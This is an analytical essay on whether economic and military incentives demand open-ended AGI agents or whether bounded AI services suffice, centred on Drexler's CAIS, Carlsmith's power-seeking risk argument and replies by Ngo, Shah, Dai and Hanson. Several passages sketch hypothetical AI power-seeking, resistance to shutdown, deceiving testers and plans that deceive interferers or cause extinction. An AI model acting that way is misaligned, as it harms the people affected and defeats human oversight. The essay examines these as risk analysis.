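# Do economic and military incentives require general-purpose AGI agents, or are narrow AI services enough?

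## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Many writers on its dangers have pictured it as an agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world on its own initiative. They have also expected companies and governments to find such an agent almost irresistible because of what it could do for them. Drexler (2019), an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, disputed that expectation in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that a large collection of limited AI services could supply everything of practical value that people hope to get from AGI.

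Drexler makes his claim about motives in one sentence of section 12.3. He grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations will encourage people to develop open-ended, self-directed, human-like agents. But he says the stronger drives, which he lists as military competition, economic competition and the improvement of human welfare, "do not in themselves call for such agents". A customer wants a car driven or a spacecraft designed, and a general wants an opponent disarmed. They care about how good and reliable the service is, and how much time, money and effort it takes to get it.

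This claim is narrower than it may seem. Drexler thinks AGI agents are possible, and even likely unless somebody actively prevents them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, explains his point as being that AI could transform the world without agentic systems having to come first. He also writes that people will want AI systems that plan and act, and some of the services he has in mind are agents. The dispute is over one kind of agent and one kind of reason for building it, so the definitions matter.

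### Definitions

A *service* is work that a system does for a client, which may be a person or another program. In Drexler's argument, services deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system returns the translated text. Services can call on narrower services, and developing new services can itself be a service. He calls a collection of services *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS) if it covers every task an AGI could do. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, contrasts a service with an AGI that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

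A *narrow system*, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, is competent in one domain or a few. A *general-purpose model* is competent in many. It may do bounded tasks one at a time or serve as the core of an agent.

*Tool AI* works out options, displays them and leaves every action to a human. A route planner that shows three ways home is a tool in this sense. A self-driving car is not, because it steers itself, but Drexler still counts driving as a service. "Service" is therefore the wider term, and someone can defend AI services without insisting on a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action.

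Drexler uses *AGI agent* to mean a single, opaque system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world and modifies itself. Such an agent contains the means to develop its own new capabilities. In the services model, those means are separate from the finished product, as a factory is separate from the cars it makes.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the field still has no standard definition of "agent", and they quote two leading companies whose definitions stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Neither definition requires self-modification or an unending goal, so a company can sell many agents in either sense without ever building an AGI agent in Drexler's sense.

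### Breadth, freedom and goals

Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. *Breadth of competence* is the range of tasks that a system does well. *Freedom to act* is the extent to which it acts without instructions or approval for each step. *Open-endedness* means that its goal has no point at which the task is finished. Four examples show how much these properties can vary independently.

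| System | Breadth of competence | Freedom to act | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Picks every move itself, but can affect only the board | Ends with the game |
| Translation model | One kind of task, perhaps with wide knowledge behind it | Returns a text and does nothing else | Ends with the text |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Wide, because its core is a general-purpose model | High where the user allows it: many steps from one prompt | Ends when the requested software is done |
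| Hypothetical profit-maximising AI | Wide | Complete: it buys, hires and invests without asking | Has no end, since more profit is always possible |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly rated real systems on scales from 0 to 5. They rated a Waymo self-driving car as more autonomous but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools. The car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

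Their scales also include the complexity of a system's goals, which is easy to mistake for open-endedness. The Waymo car scores 4 because it must balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic law, but its task ends when the trip does. The profit-maximiser's goal is simple to state and has no end point. Ambition doesn't make a task open-ended either. Drexler's later essay *The Platform* points out that a model could draw up a plan that spans decades and mobilises vast resources, and still be doing a bounded task. Somebody would then compare the plan with others and usually discard it.

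An AI agent's autonomy depends largely on how it is configured. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The paper keeps the model and the request the same and describes five levels of autonomy, which differ in the user's role. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) also attributes an agent's autonomy to its configuration, regardless of its tools. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which users can configure to complete many steps from one prompt. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its owner allows, to help organisations decide how much autonomy to grant. Advanced coding agents rank as operators on the capability scale, below managers and decision-makers.

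By Drexler's definitions, a coding agent is a service, even though its breadth and freedom might make it look like an early AGI agent. He anticipated such systems, saying that agents that are artificial, intelligent and general are "surely useful" and fall within comprehensive services. The popularity of coding agents therefore cannot refute him by itself.

But this defence weakens the claim, because the more kinds of agent count as services, the less the claim rules out. A company could give its AI a new profit target every quarter. Each target has an end date, so each quarter's work is formally bounded, but over ten years the company might behave much as it would under the profit-maximiser. Drexler concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents. He also names "money-maximizers" as an example of the open-ended agents that people may well choose to build, and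 says this prospect presents particularly difficult problems.

### Agency by degrees

If there is no bright line, it helps to have a way of saying that one system is more of an agent than another. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer four marks of agency, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Underspecification*: the system can reach a goal without being told how.
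- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if built to achieve some particular, measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, picks and reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It searches for related work, decides which papers are relevant and compiles the review. The result is the same sort of document, but the system now makes decisions that the researcher used to make. Running without an operator is not enough for agency. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots highly autonomous but not agentic, because the robots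 work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

The same paper asserts that there are significant economic and military incentives to build increasingly agentic systems. This need not contradict Drexler, because a system can score much higher on all four marks before its goal becomes open-ended. The automatic literature review, for example, scores higher than the search engine on underspecification and directness, but it still stops when the review is written. Chan and colleagues describe degrees of agency and the pressures on developers to increase it, whereas Drexler makes a claim about the highest degree.

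*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about a different kind of system. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. *Advanced* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Planning* means that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use the answers in its plans.

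These conditions exclude many AI systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is a planner in Carlsmith's sense, but it models only the game of Go, not the wider world. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because a user asked for one doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

The conditions don't require an APS system to modify itself, have long-term or open-ended goals, or be a single system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's strategic work with several components. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans that should score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. No single component aims to maximise the company's earnings, but together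 they form a system that plans strategically to do so.

Drexler and Carlsmith could agree on every fact about how this arrangement is built, yet Drexler could cite it as a good example of services while Carlsmith counts it as an APS system. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents, which are not Carlsmith's focus when he discusses incentives. Evidence that buyers want strategic planners would therefore support Carlsmith, but it would not count against Drexler's claim unless it also showed that buyers want planners whose work never ends.

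### What counts as an incentive

"Incentive" is also ambiguous. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build APS systems, and he uses "incentives" to cover all three.

*Usefulness* is the most obvious reason to build agents. Many tasks people care about, such as selling a product or running a series of experiments, seem to need a system that can foresee the results of its actions and choose accordingly. If so, people will want agents to do them.

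*Available techniques* are a separate matter, because training an agent may be the cheapest way to do a task that does not need one. A company with hundreds of different jobs to automate, and little data on most of them, might find it more efficient to train one broad planner and adapt it to each job than to build hundreds of specialised systems.

*By-products* arise without anyone deciding to build an agent. Training a system hard enough on a seemingly harmless task, such as predicting text, might produce one that plans internally, and its developers might be unable to tell. Simple systems that interact in complicated ways could also start to behave like an agent.

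Carlsmith offers an analogy to explain why he uses one word for all this. Suppose that people will pay a lot for tables, and that the only way to make a table, or the cheapest, is to use flammable wood. Then, in his usage, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones.

Drexler denies only that these properties are useful "in themselves." Armies, firms and hospitals want tables, for example, and don't need them to burn. That would be true even if flammable wood were the only material anyone could buy.

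Elsewhere in the report, Drexler addresses the other two reasons. He argues that self-transforming agents would be harder to build than services, but this is a forecast about engineering and could be wrong even if his point about demand is right. He is more cautious about by-products. He thinks automated AI research need not produce AGI agents, but he wants further study of the possibility that coupled services will develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

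Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, so the two come closest to direct disagreement there. He holds the view tentatively. He thinks people have a poor track record of predicting that an AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use that ability for it. For example, before a program could play the video game StarCraft well, one might have expected this to require human-like high-level planning, and he is unsure whether the program that now does so plans in that way.

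### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Carlsmith's larger argument is that humanity could permanently lose power to power-seeking AI systems. The second of its six steps is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. In April 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

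It would be reassuring if services could meet every practical need, because a government could then forbid AGI agents without giving up medicines, income or security. It would still have to contend with curiosity, ambition and the fear of what a rival might build. But if AGI agents can do something valuable that services cannot, every country or company that holds back loses that benefit, and those least worried about the risks gain an advantage.

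Even if Drexler is completely right on this point, some of the danger would remain. Advanced services would include building AI systems, and Drexler accepts that they would make it easier for anyone who still wanted an AGI agent to build one.

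## Why does Drexler think services are enough?

The idea that people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building agents predates Drexler's report. In 2011 and 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a simpler version called "tool AI", which had a problem that Drexler's version avoids.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In May 2011 Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and he discussed it with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an early form of the proposal. Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could predict the results of each possible action, its designers could have it report those predictions and leave the acting to people. His two-line sketch of the program computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical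 action, then prints it. He compared this to Google Maps, where the user names a destination, the software shows a route, and the user can then add constraints or ask for a different one.

Karnofsky gave a fuller statement in 2012, which a reader of the discussion site LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He divided a planning program's work into two steps. In the first, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. In the second, the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that score well, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose which second step to attach if they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that most modern software allowed this. For example, IBM's program Watson answered questions by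 itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide how to think and which of countless possible answers to pick. Karnofsky replied that this did not address the analogy with existing software such as Google Maps, which searches many routes without having any aim of its own. Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he preferred to call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

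Tallinn made the more practical objection that somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. He imagined a master program that uses the predictor to find which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world.

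If a few lines of code turn a tool into an agent, people will keep the tool only where they gain nothing by adding those lines. Companies such as Waymo have built self-driving cars, although Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". One commenter on the 2012 text listed automatic cars, high-frequency trading, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where speed and capability are reasons to let the machine act.

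None of these cases contradicts Drexler's view, because his services can act, and can even be agents, as long as their tasks are limited. Karnofsky's display step remains mainly for high-level decisions. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he expected decision-makers to ask for a choice of plans on important matters.

Karnofsky had in mind a single "tool-AGI" that could advise on anything. Drexler also changed this part of the idea, spreading the general competence over a growing collection of systems.

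### The argument step by step

Drexler makes his case in sections 10 to 13 of the 2019 report. Put in order, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. People value AI systems for the services they deliver, and for how easily they can get those services.
2. No single service needs every competence.
3. Meeting a general demand for new services takes a general ability to develop them.
4. Automated research and development can supply that ability outside any AGI agent.
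5. A collection of services that includes the development of new services can therefore do every task an AGI could do.
6. An AGI agent therefore adds no compelling practical value.

The claim that people value AI for its services is close to true by definition, since Drexler counts everything from proving a theorem to caring for a patient as a service. A counterexample would be a buyer who wants the agent for its own sake, such as a founder who wants to have created a mind, but Drexler attributes that wish to curiosity and aspiration. The claim about ease matters more, because if an AGI agent did the same jobs more cheaply, people who value AI for its services would have a reason to buy one.

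A driving system can do without theorem-proving, but the cheapest system for a task may contain much more than the task requires. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described an ideal translation system with knowledge about everything in the world, because a translator of a chemistry book does better with some chemistry and any translator does better with some grasp of human motives. The system is still only a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another, but it has far more knowledge than any one translation needs. A developer might well build one broad system to avoid working out in advance which knowledge each job will need. That would not make the system an AGI agent, but it means that the second premise gives no reason to expect narrow services.

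The third premise holds because nobody can list in advance every service that people will want. Drexler describes developing a new service as ordinary engineering: defining its function, designing, testing and deploying it, then upgrading it based on feedback. But sometimes a user can skip development by describing an unfamiliar job to a language model, and get a usable result at once. This makes new services cheaper, which supports Drexler's argument, but it also blurs his distinction between the development process and its products, which he compares to a factory and its cars, because the finished product now does some of the adapting.

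### The premise that carries the weight

The rest of Drexler's argument depends on the premise about automated research. If only an AGI agent could create new capabilities, anyone who wanted an unlimited supply of new services would need one. Drexler gives two arguments that an AGI agent is not needed for this.

One of Drexler's arguments is that AI research consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, which developers can automate one at a time. Researchers choose components and training methods, assemble data, decide how to measure performance, train the system and revise it in light of the results. In 2018 Drexler pointed to AI systems that already designed neural networks better than human specialists did. He also recalled a senior person at the AI company DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, would require human judgement. DeepMind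 then published a method that outperformed people at it. Because better tools help researchers build still better ones, the technology as a whole can improve recursively without any single program rewriting itself. Over time, people would do less technical work and spend more time describing tasks and judging results.

Drexler's other argument starts from his opponents' scenario, in which a breakthrough allows an agent to improve itself until it is superintelligent. The agent must contain something that is good at building AI before it acquires the wider competence to model the world and carry out a plan to seize control. Its developers could apply the same ability to ordinary products, and they would already have had practice with weaker predecessors. Drexler sees no compelling reason for them to "package and seal" the development process in an opaque box instead.

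This is the stronger of the two arguments because it applies to any breakthrough, including unforeseen ones. Its weak point is the assumption that developers can use an agent's AI-building ability without using the agent itself. Perhaps good research depends on one system that keeps track of a whole programme of work for months, in which case developers would have to use the agent. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), raised a similar but broader objection in a reply to Drexler, arguing that splitting such systems into services may fail to capture "the heart of intelligence".

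Drexler argues that human supervision does not have to slow services down. He says basic research needs little human intervention because it produces building blocks that need not affect the outside world directly. Applications do need guidance, but he regards this as part of the job, since a developer who wants to serve people has to find out what they want.

### What follows from the premises

Drexler defines CAIS so that "comprehensive" covers the same range of abilities as "general" does in AGI. Comprehensive services include coordinating other services and presenting them through one seamless interface, so a user might not be able to tell the collection from a single obedient AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example because they think it is infeasible.

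However, defining comprehensive services does not show that they are feasible. A critic who doubts that research can be automated in pieces can accept the definition and still conclude that nobody will ever build them. The equivalence also covers only the range of tasks. Two firms can offer the same services while one is faster, cheaper and more reliable.

Drexler's conclusion that AGI agents have "no compelling value" therefore requires services to roughly match them in quality and cost as well as range. The strength of his wording varies. He denies that AGI agents have any compelling value in the heading of section 12, calls the practical incentives "surprisingly weak" in the summary beneath it, and refers to "relatively low marginal instrumental value" in section 14. The last version is the easiest to defend. It concerns how much an AGI agent would add for somebody who already has comprehensive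 services.

Drexler's argument also depends on comprehensive services arriving before AGI agents. Without those services, a working and obedient AGI agent would be enormously valuable, and the argument would give its owner no reason to do without it. Drexler expected services to come first because they grow out of existing research in small steps, whereas AGI agents seemed to need conceptual breakthroughs.

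### Does an agent only look simpler?

Drexler calls it an illusion that one general agent is simpler than thousands of services and the machinery to coordinate them. This matters because simpler systems are often cheaper to build. Designing a spacecraft and negotiating its launch contract, for example, takes orbital mechanics, materials science, contract law and some means of bringing the right knowledge to each part of the work. A diagram would show these functions as separate, connected boxes in the services model and as a single box in the AGI model, but the single box has to contain all the same functions. If the agent also improves itself, the box must contain the equivalent of a fully automated AI research laboratory.

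Drexler argues that an AGI agent would have to do everything the services do and also meet further requirements. All the functions must fit into a single autonomous system that modifies itself, and that system's goals must motivate every useful task and no others. Drexler finds the benefit of combining the functions this way "difficult to see".

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* identifies a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of his thinking. Here, that means not assuming that learning, planning and acting belong in a single AI system just because a person does all three with one brain.

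Drexler is right that the functions must exist somewhere, but engineers don't necessarily have to design them one by one. A developer who trains a large network on a huge body of text can get translation, summarising and programming from the same training run, without specifying a mechanism for any of them. The resulting network may be extremely complicated inside and still be easier to make than separately designed functions. Incentives depend on the developer's effort, while Drexler's argument is mainly about the complexity of the mechanism.

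### What separate parts make possible

Drexler also lists things developers can do with services that would be hard with a single opaque agent. They can test a component by itself. For instance, a model that predicts human preferences is easier to evaluate alone than inside an agent that might have an incentive to deceive its testers. Developers can also reuse components that have proved reliable, and control what information each one receives and how much it keeps.

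They can also commission competing implementations. Engineers on complex projects often compare several proposals, send them for independent review and appoint a "red team" to attack the design. Drexler thinks these checks would still work with superintelligent systems, provided the systems are diverse and independent. He contrasts this with an argument from the older literature that several superintelligent AGIs with the same knowledge and goals would reason so alike that they would amount to one. If so, asking one of them to check another's work would be of little use.

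These advantages give buyers a practical reason to prefer services, but only to the extent that buyers care about reliability or a regulator makes them care. The advantages also shrink if the parts are less independent than they look. For example, ten reviewers that run on the same underlying model may all miss the same error.

### Revisions after large language models

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Its successors could do many jobs that he had expected would require separate systems. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs".

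Matthew Barnett had made this point in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He still agreed with much of the report, but he thought it had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The report gave him the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Barnett allowed that Drexler may not have meant this, and the 2019 report does describe developers combining generic components with resources that others have already built. But it does not describe a single component that supplies most of the capability in almost every service.

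In July 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section on the Alignment Forum. From that review and his later essays, we can roughly judge how well the expectations of 2019 have held up.

| Expectation in 2019 | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| A system can finish learning before it goes to work | Held: developers commonly train a model and then deploy a frozen copy |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | Held, with flaws: language models do this as part of their general competence |
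| AI will take over AI research piece by piece | Held so far: models generate training data and give feedback on other models' answers |
| Specialised systems will supply specialised services | Largely failed: one model can translate, summarise, converse and write code |
| AGI agents will need conceptual breakthroughs | In doubt: by 2023 Drexler thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had expected |

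The two setbacks affect different parts of the argument. Drexler conceded in 2023 that the generality of language models significantly, though not decisively, undercuts the claim that a single system only looks simpler. It does little to weaken the claim that bounded services are enough, because a general model can do bounded jobs. Drexler now says generality makes specialisation easier, since a developer can adapt a broad model to a role with some further training or just a well-written prompt.

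The prospect that AGI agents will be easier to build is a bigger problem for Drexler. His argument that they would have low marginal value assumed that they would arrive after comprehensive services, but if they no longer need a breakthrough, they might arrive first. In the 2023 review, he still thought that services had reduced the value of AGI agents, but he also thought that people would likely develop them.

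Since 2024 Drexler has developed his view in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where he has tried to recover part of the case for specialists by comparing the computing needed to train large and small models. That computing grows roughly with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Efficient developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so the computing grows with the square of the model's size. *Orchestrating Intelligence* calculates that the computing used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and they would produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar.

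The calculation is correct, but it makes the specialists look better than they are. It counts parameters as if each model stored different knowledge, although every specialist would need its own grasp of grammar and common sense. On the same assumptions, the 100 models would also train on 10 times as much text in total as the large model, and the 10,000 would train on 100 times as much. Unless the models shared most of that text, developers would have to find much more of it, and good specialist text is scarce.

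Drexler acknowledges that specialisation has other drawbacks. The people who know medicine or engineering mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and they rarely know how to train models. AI companies have instead kept enlarging general models, because "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human coordination". He expects AI assistants to remove this barrier, for example by guiding cardiologists through building a cardiology model.

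His best example of the new arrangement is Biomni, a biomedical research system from a group at Stanford. A language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is good evidence that developers can get wide competence by combining parts, but weaker evidence for a population of specialist AI models, because much of the collection is conventional software and data, and a general model does the directing. The essay's survey of the wider industry is weaker evidence still. Drexler had a chatbot write it from an automated research report, and he warns readers not to cite its details as facts.

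Drexler now describes generality as a specialised role. The large model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and delegates to other systems that have deeper expertise. He had already included coordination among the services in 2019, but he is now willing to put more general competence into a single component.

The later essays therefore base the case for services mainly on their bounded goals, and much less on their narrowness. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the newsletter's first two years, Drexler describes how an institution could take on a very large project. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. The results feed into revised plans. He concludes that no undertaking, however large, requires "free-running agents pursuing open-ended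 objectives". He accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. But he argues that such goals come from how people design systems and set tasks, and that high capability does not depend on them.

This version holds up much better than the 2019 version now that general models exist. It also requires a great deal of trust in whoever sets the tasks. Drexler notes in the 2025 essay that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. If its owner gave such a model an open-ended goal, every system under it could still be doing a bounded job.

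## Can bounded systems working together match a single agent?

Drexler's argument requires services to match an AGI agent in quality and cost as well as in range. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, doubted that they could. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that making each service more powerful makes it easier to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent, but harder to ensure that each service is safe by itself.

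The difficulty with weak services affects incentives, because buyers have a practical reason to want one unified system if it outperforms a collection of modest services, even if they would prefer the collection for its safety. The difficulty with powerful services matters to anyone who hopes that services would be a safe substitute.

### Tasks that resist division

Ngo gave the essay he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. He had formed this impression from conversations and reading, it drew on much of his background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

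Language models have since made this example evidence for both sides. One model can read the sources, form a view of them and write the essay, which is the kind of integration Ngo had in mind. But the job is still bounded, and the model stops when the essay is finished.

Ngo accepted that an AGI might have parts, but he objected to requiring that humans specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. He expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to outcompete those divided up by humans, because people don't know what the best cognitive structures look like. He added that if any component that does useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a system of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

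He also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for different tasks. If services overlap in this way, merging them may be more efficient, especially if the merged system can learn a new task quickly without retraining.

Even if the separate services exist, something has to choose which ones to use for an unfamiliar task, divide the work and combine the results. Ngo called this an overseer. It would probably need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to run for a very long time to monitor complex plans as other services carried them out. Such an overseer is hard to reconcile with a system in which every service finishes a limited job. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it.

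Ngo guessed that Drexler would also build the overseer from bounded services. For instance, one service might propose the next step, another set that step's budget, and a third compare progress with the plan. They would then disagree about how well a divided overseer performs compared with an undivided one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a long summary of Drexler's report, agreed in the discussion of Ngo's essay that decomposability was the crux.

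### A plan maker and a plan executor

Shah suggested a simple division of labor in a 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. A "plan maker" spends an hour producing a plan for a long-term task. A "plan executor" takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each has a bounded job, so each could be a service, and together they could take on almost any task.

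Shah first claimed that the pair would not have convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that help with almost any final goal. Dai replied that a plan maker with a one-hour limit, asked for a plan to cure cancer, could still propose one that deceives people who might interfere, or even one that causes human extinction. A person could read such a plan and reject it, but somebody in a hurry to build an AGI might remove that stage and have the plan maker write its plans for a machine to execute directly.

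Shah admitted his claim was wrong. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, one level above the services. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't say exactly why.

Dai then asked why it would be hard to build an AGI once such services existed, since someone could connect a plan maker to an executor that calls on other services over the internet. Shah thought that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody has trained the whole system towards one goal, and its goal depends on what the user asks the plan maker to do. People can also inspect its plans and change its goal, whereas Drexler's AGI agent is opaque and might resist the change.

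This exchange supports Drexler on incentives, because if two bounded services can handle a long and varied project, the buyer does not need a system with an unending goal of its own. It supports him much less on safety, because the safeguards come from inspecting plans. If the user skips that step, the time limit on each part does little to make up for it.

Carlsmith's automated chief executive uses the same arrangement with four modules instead of two. Carlsmith stresses that the company deliberately designed the modules to plan together. The division lets humans take over some of the modules, including oversight, but he notes that this changes little if the human's part does not meaningfully constrain what the system does. He also expects people to slow down faster systems, which would give companies a reason to automate the remaining human parts.

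### Drexler's replies on integration

Shah himself had doubts about services because of the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task without designing its internal parts. In computer vision and language processing, such systems had outperformed those that engineers built from separate modules. Shah concluded that, with enough data, computing power and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system would outperform a transparent collection of services at any particular task. He conceded that the collection would cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

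Drexler answered in emails that Shah published with his permission. He made three points:

- Services can use the same means of integration as the inside of an agent. They can exchange vectors (lists of numbers that carry meaning for the networks but not for people), and developers can train services together if they often work together.
- End-to-end training needs an end, and a broad set of tasks has many different ones. A system that is good at everything cannot come from treating everything as one task.
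- Most fields have little to say to each other directly. Drexler's list includes organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and he thought the sparse links between them reflected the tasks themselves, independent of human limitations.

Language models have weakened the point about many ends, since training a network on the single task of predicting text teaches it many others. The point about sparse links is also weaker, because a model that has learned about one field often seems to do better in others. The point about shared means of integration still stands, but as Shah noted at the time, the more closely services are integrated, the harder it is for people to tell what information each one has or whether one of them is misbehaving. A collection of services that has to become opaque to match a unified agent loses much of what made it attractive, which is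 the other side of Ngo's dilemma.

Two years later Shah restated his view in a way that left more room for both designs. He argued that each task has some level of data, computing and model size above which an end-to-end system outperforms a structured system assembled from parts, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. As resources grow, end-to-end systems take over work that structured systems used to do, while people build new structured systems for work that was previously out of reach. The most complex tasks at any given time therefore go to structured systems. Shah expected this pattern to hold until AI was a little beyond human level, and made no forecast after that.

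### The test from self-driving cars

The car industry has tried both designs for automated driving. In the modular design, one component identifies the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and another chooses a path. Engineers can test each component separately. In the end-to-end design, one network turns camera images into a path or into steering and pedal movements.

Waymo built its cars' driving system from modules with learned components inside them, and opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla switched to an end-to-end network for city streets with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which it released widely in 2024. The company said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car.

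The modular design therefore reached driverless service years earlier, as Shah's account would predict for a hard task with limited resources. But the comparison is rough, since Waymo also used laser sensors, detailed maps and a restricted service area. The two designs have also been converging. UniAD, a driving system presented in 2023, keeps separate modules for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together to improve the final plan. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental end-to-end model built on Google's Gemini. It needed a lot of computing power, could handle only a few image frames at a time and did not use laser sensors.

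If end-to-end driving completely replaces modular systems, Ngo will have been right that systems divided into parts by human designers are uncompetitive in this industry. Drexler's claim about demand would still hold, because a car run by one large network still takes a passenger to an address and stops, so all the integration is within a single service.

### How big are the lumps?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treats the dispute as a question about the size of "lumps". He describes a lump as a large set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several would. Ngo and Shah expect large lumps in AI, while Drexler expects small ones.

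Hanson compares the case against AI services with an old argument about companies. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would produce one dominant monopolist in each industry, and that these would merge into a few giants. Most scholars today do not expect this even of unregulated firms. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks the critics of AI services repeat the mistake about monopolies and also overestimate, as beginners do, how easy it is to build large software without structure. He expected AI systems of wider scope to need much more internal structure than those of 2019.

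This is a good reason to doubt that bigger is generally better, but it doesn't tell us how large the units will be. A firm should do its own work under the conditions in Ngo's essay example, where every sentence depends on a changing view of the whole and no contract could describe in advance what the writer needs to know. AI also changes some of the costs. A company that doubles its staff has to recruit, train and motivate new people, while a developer can run another copy of a model that already has the same knowledge and habits. This makes a large team of copies cheaper to assemble, but it also makes it less clear whether to call the team many services or one system.

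Moving information between the copies can still introduce errors, and even rare errors can add up. Suppose a project needs twenty handoffs between systems to go right, and each does so 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the project's chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. A checker that halves the error rate raises that to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of success, each handoff would have to go right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

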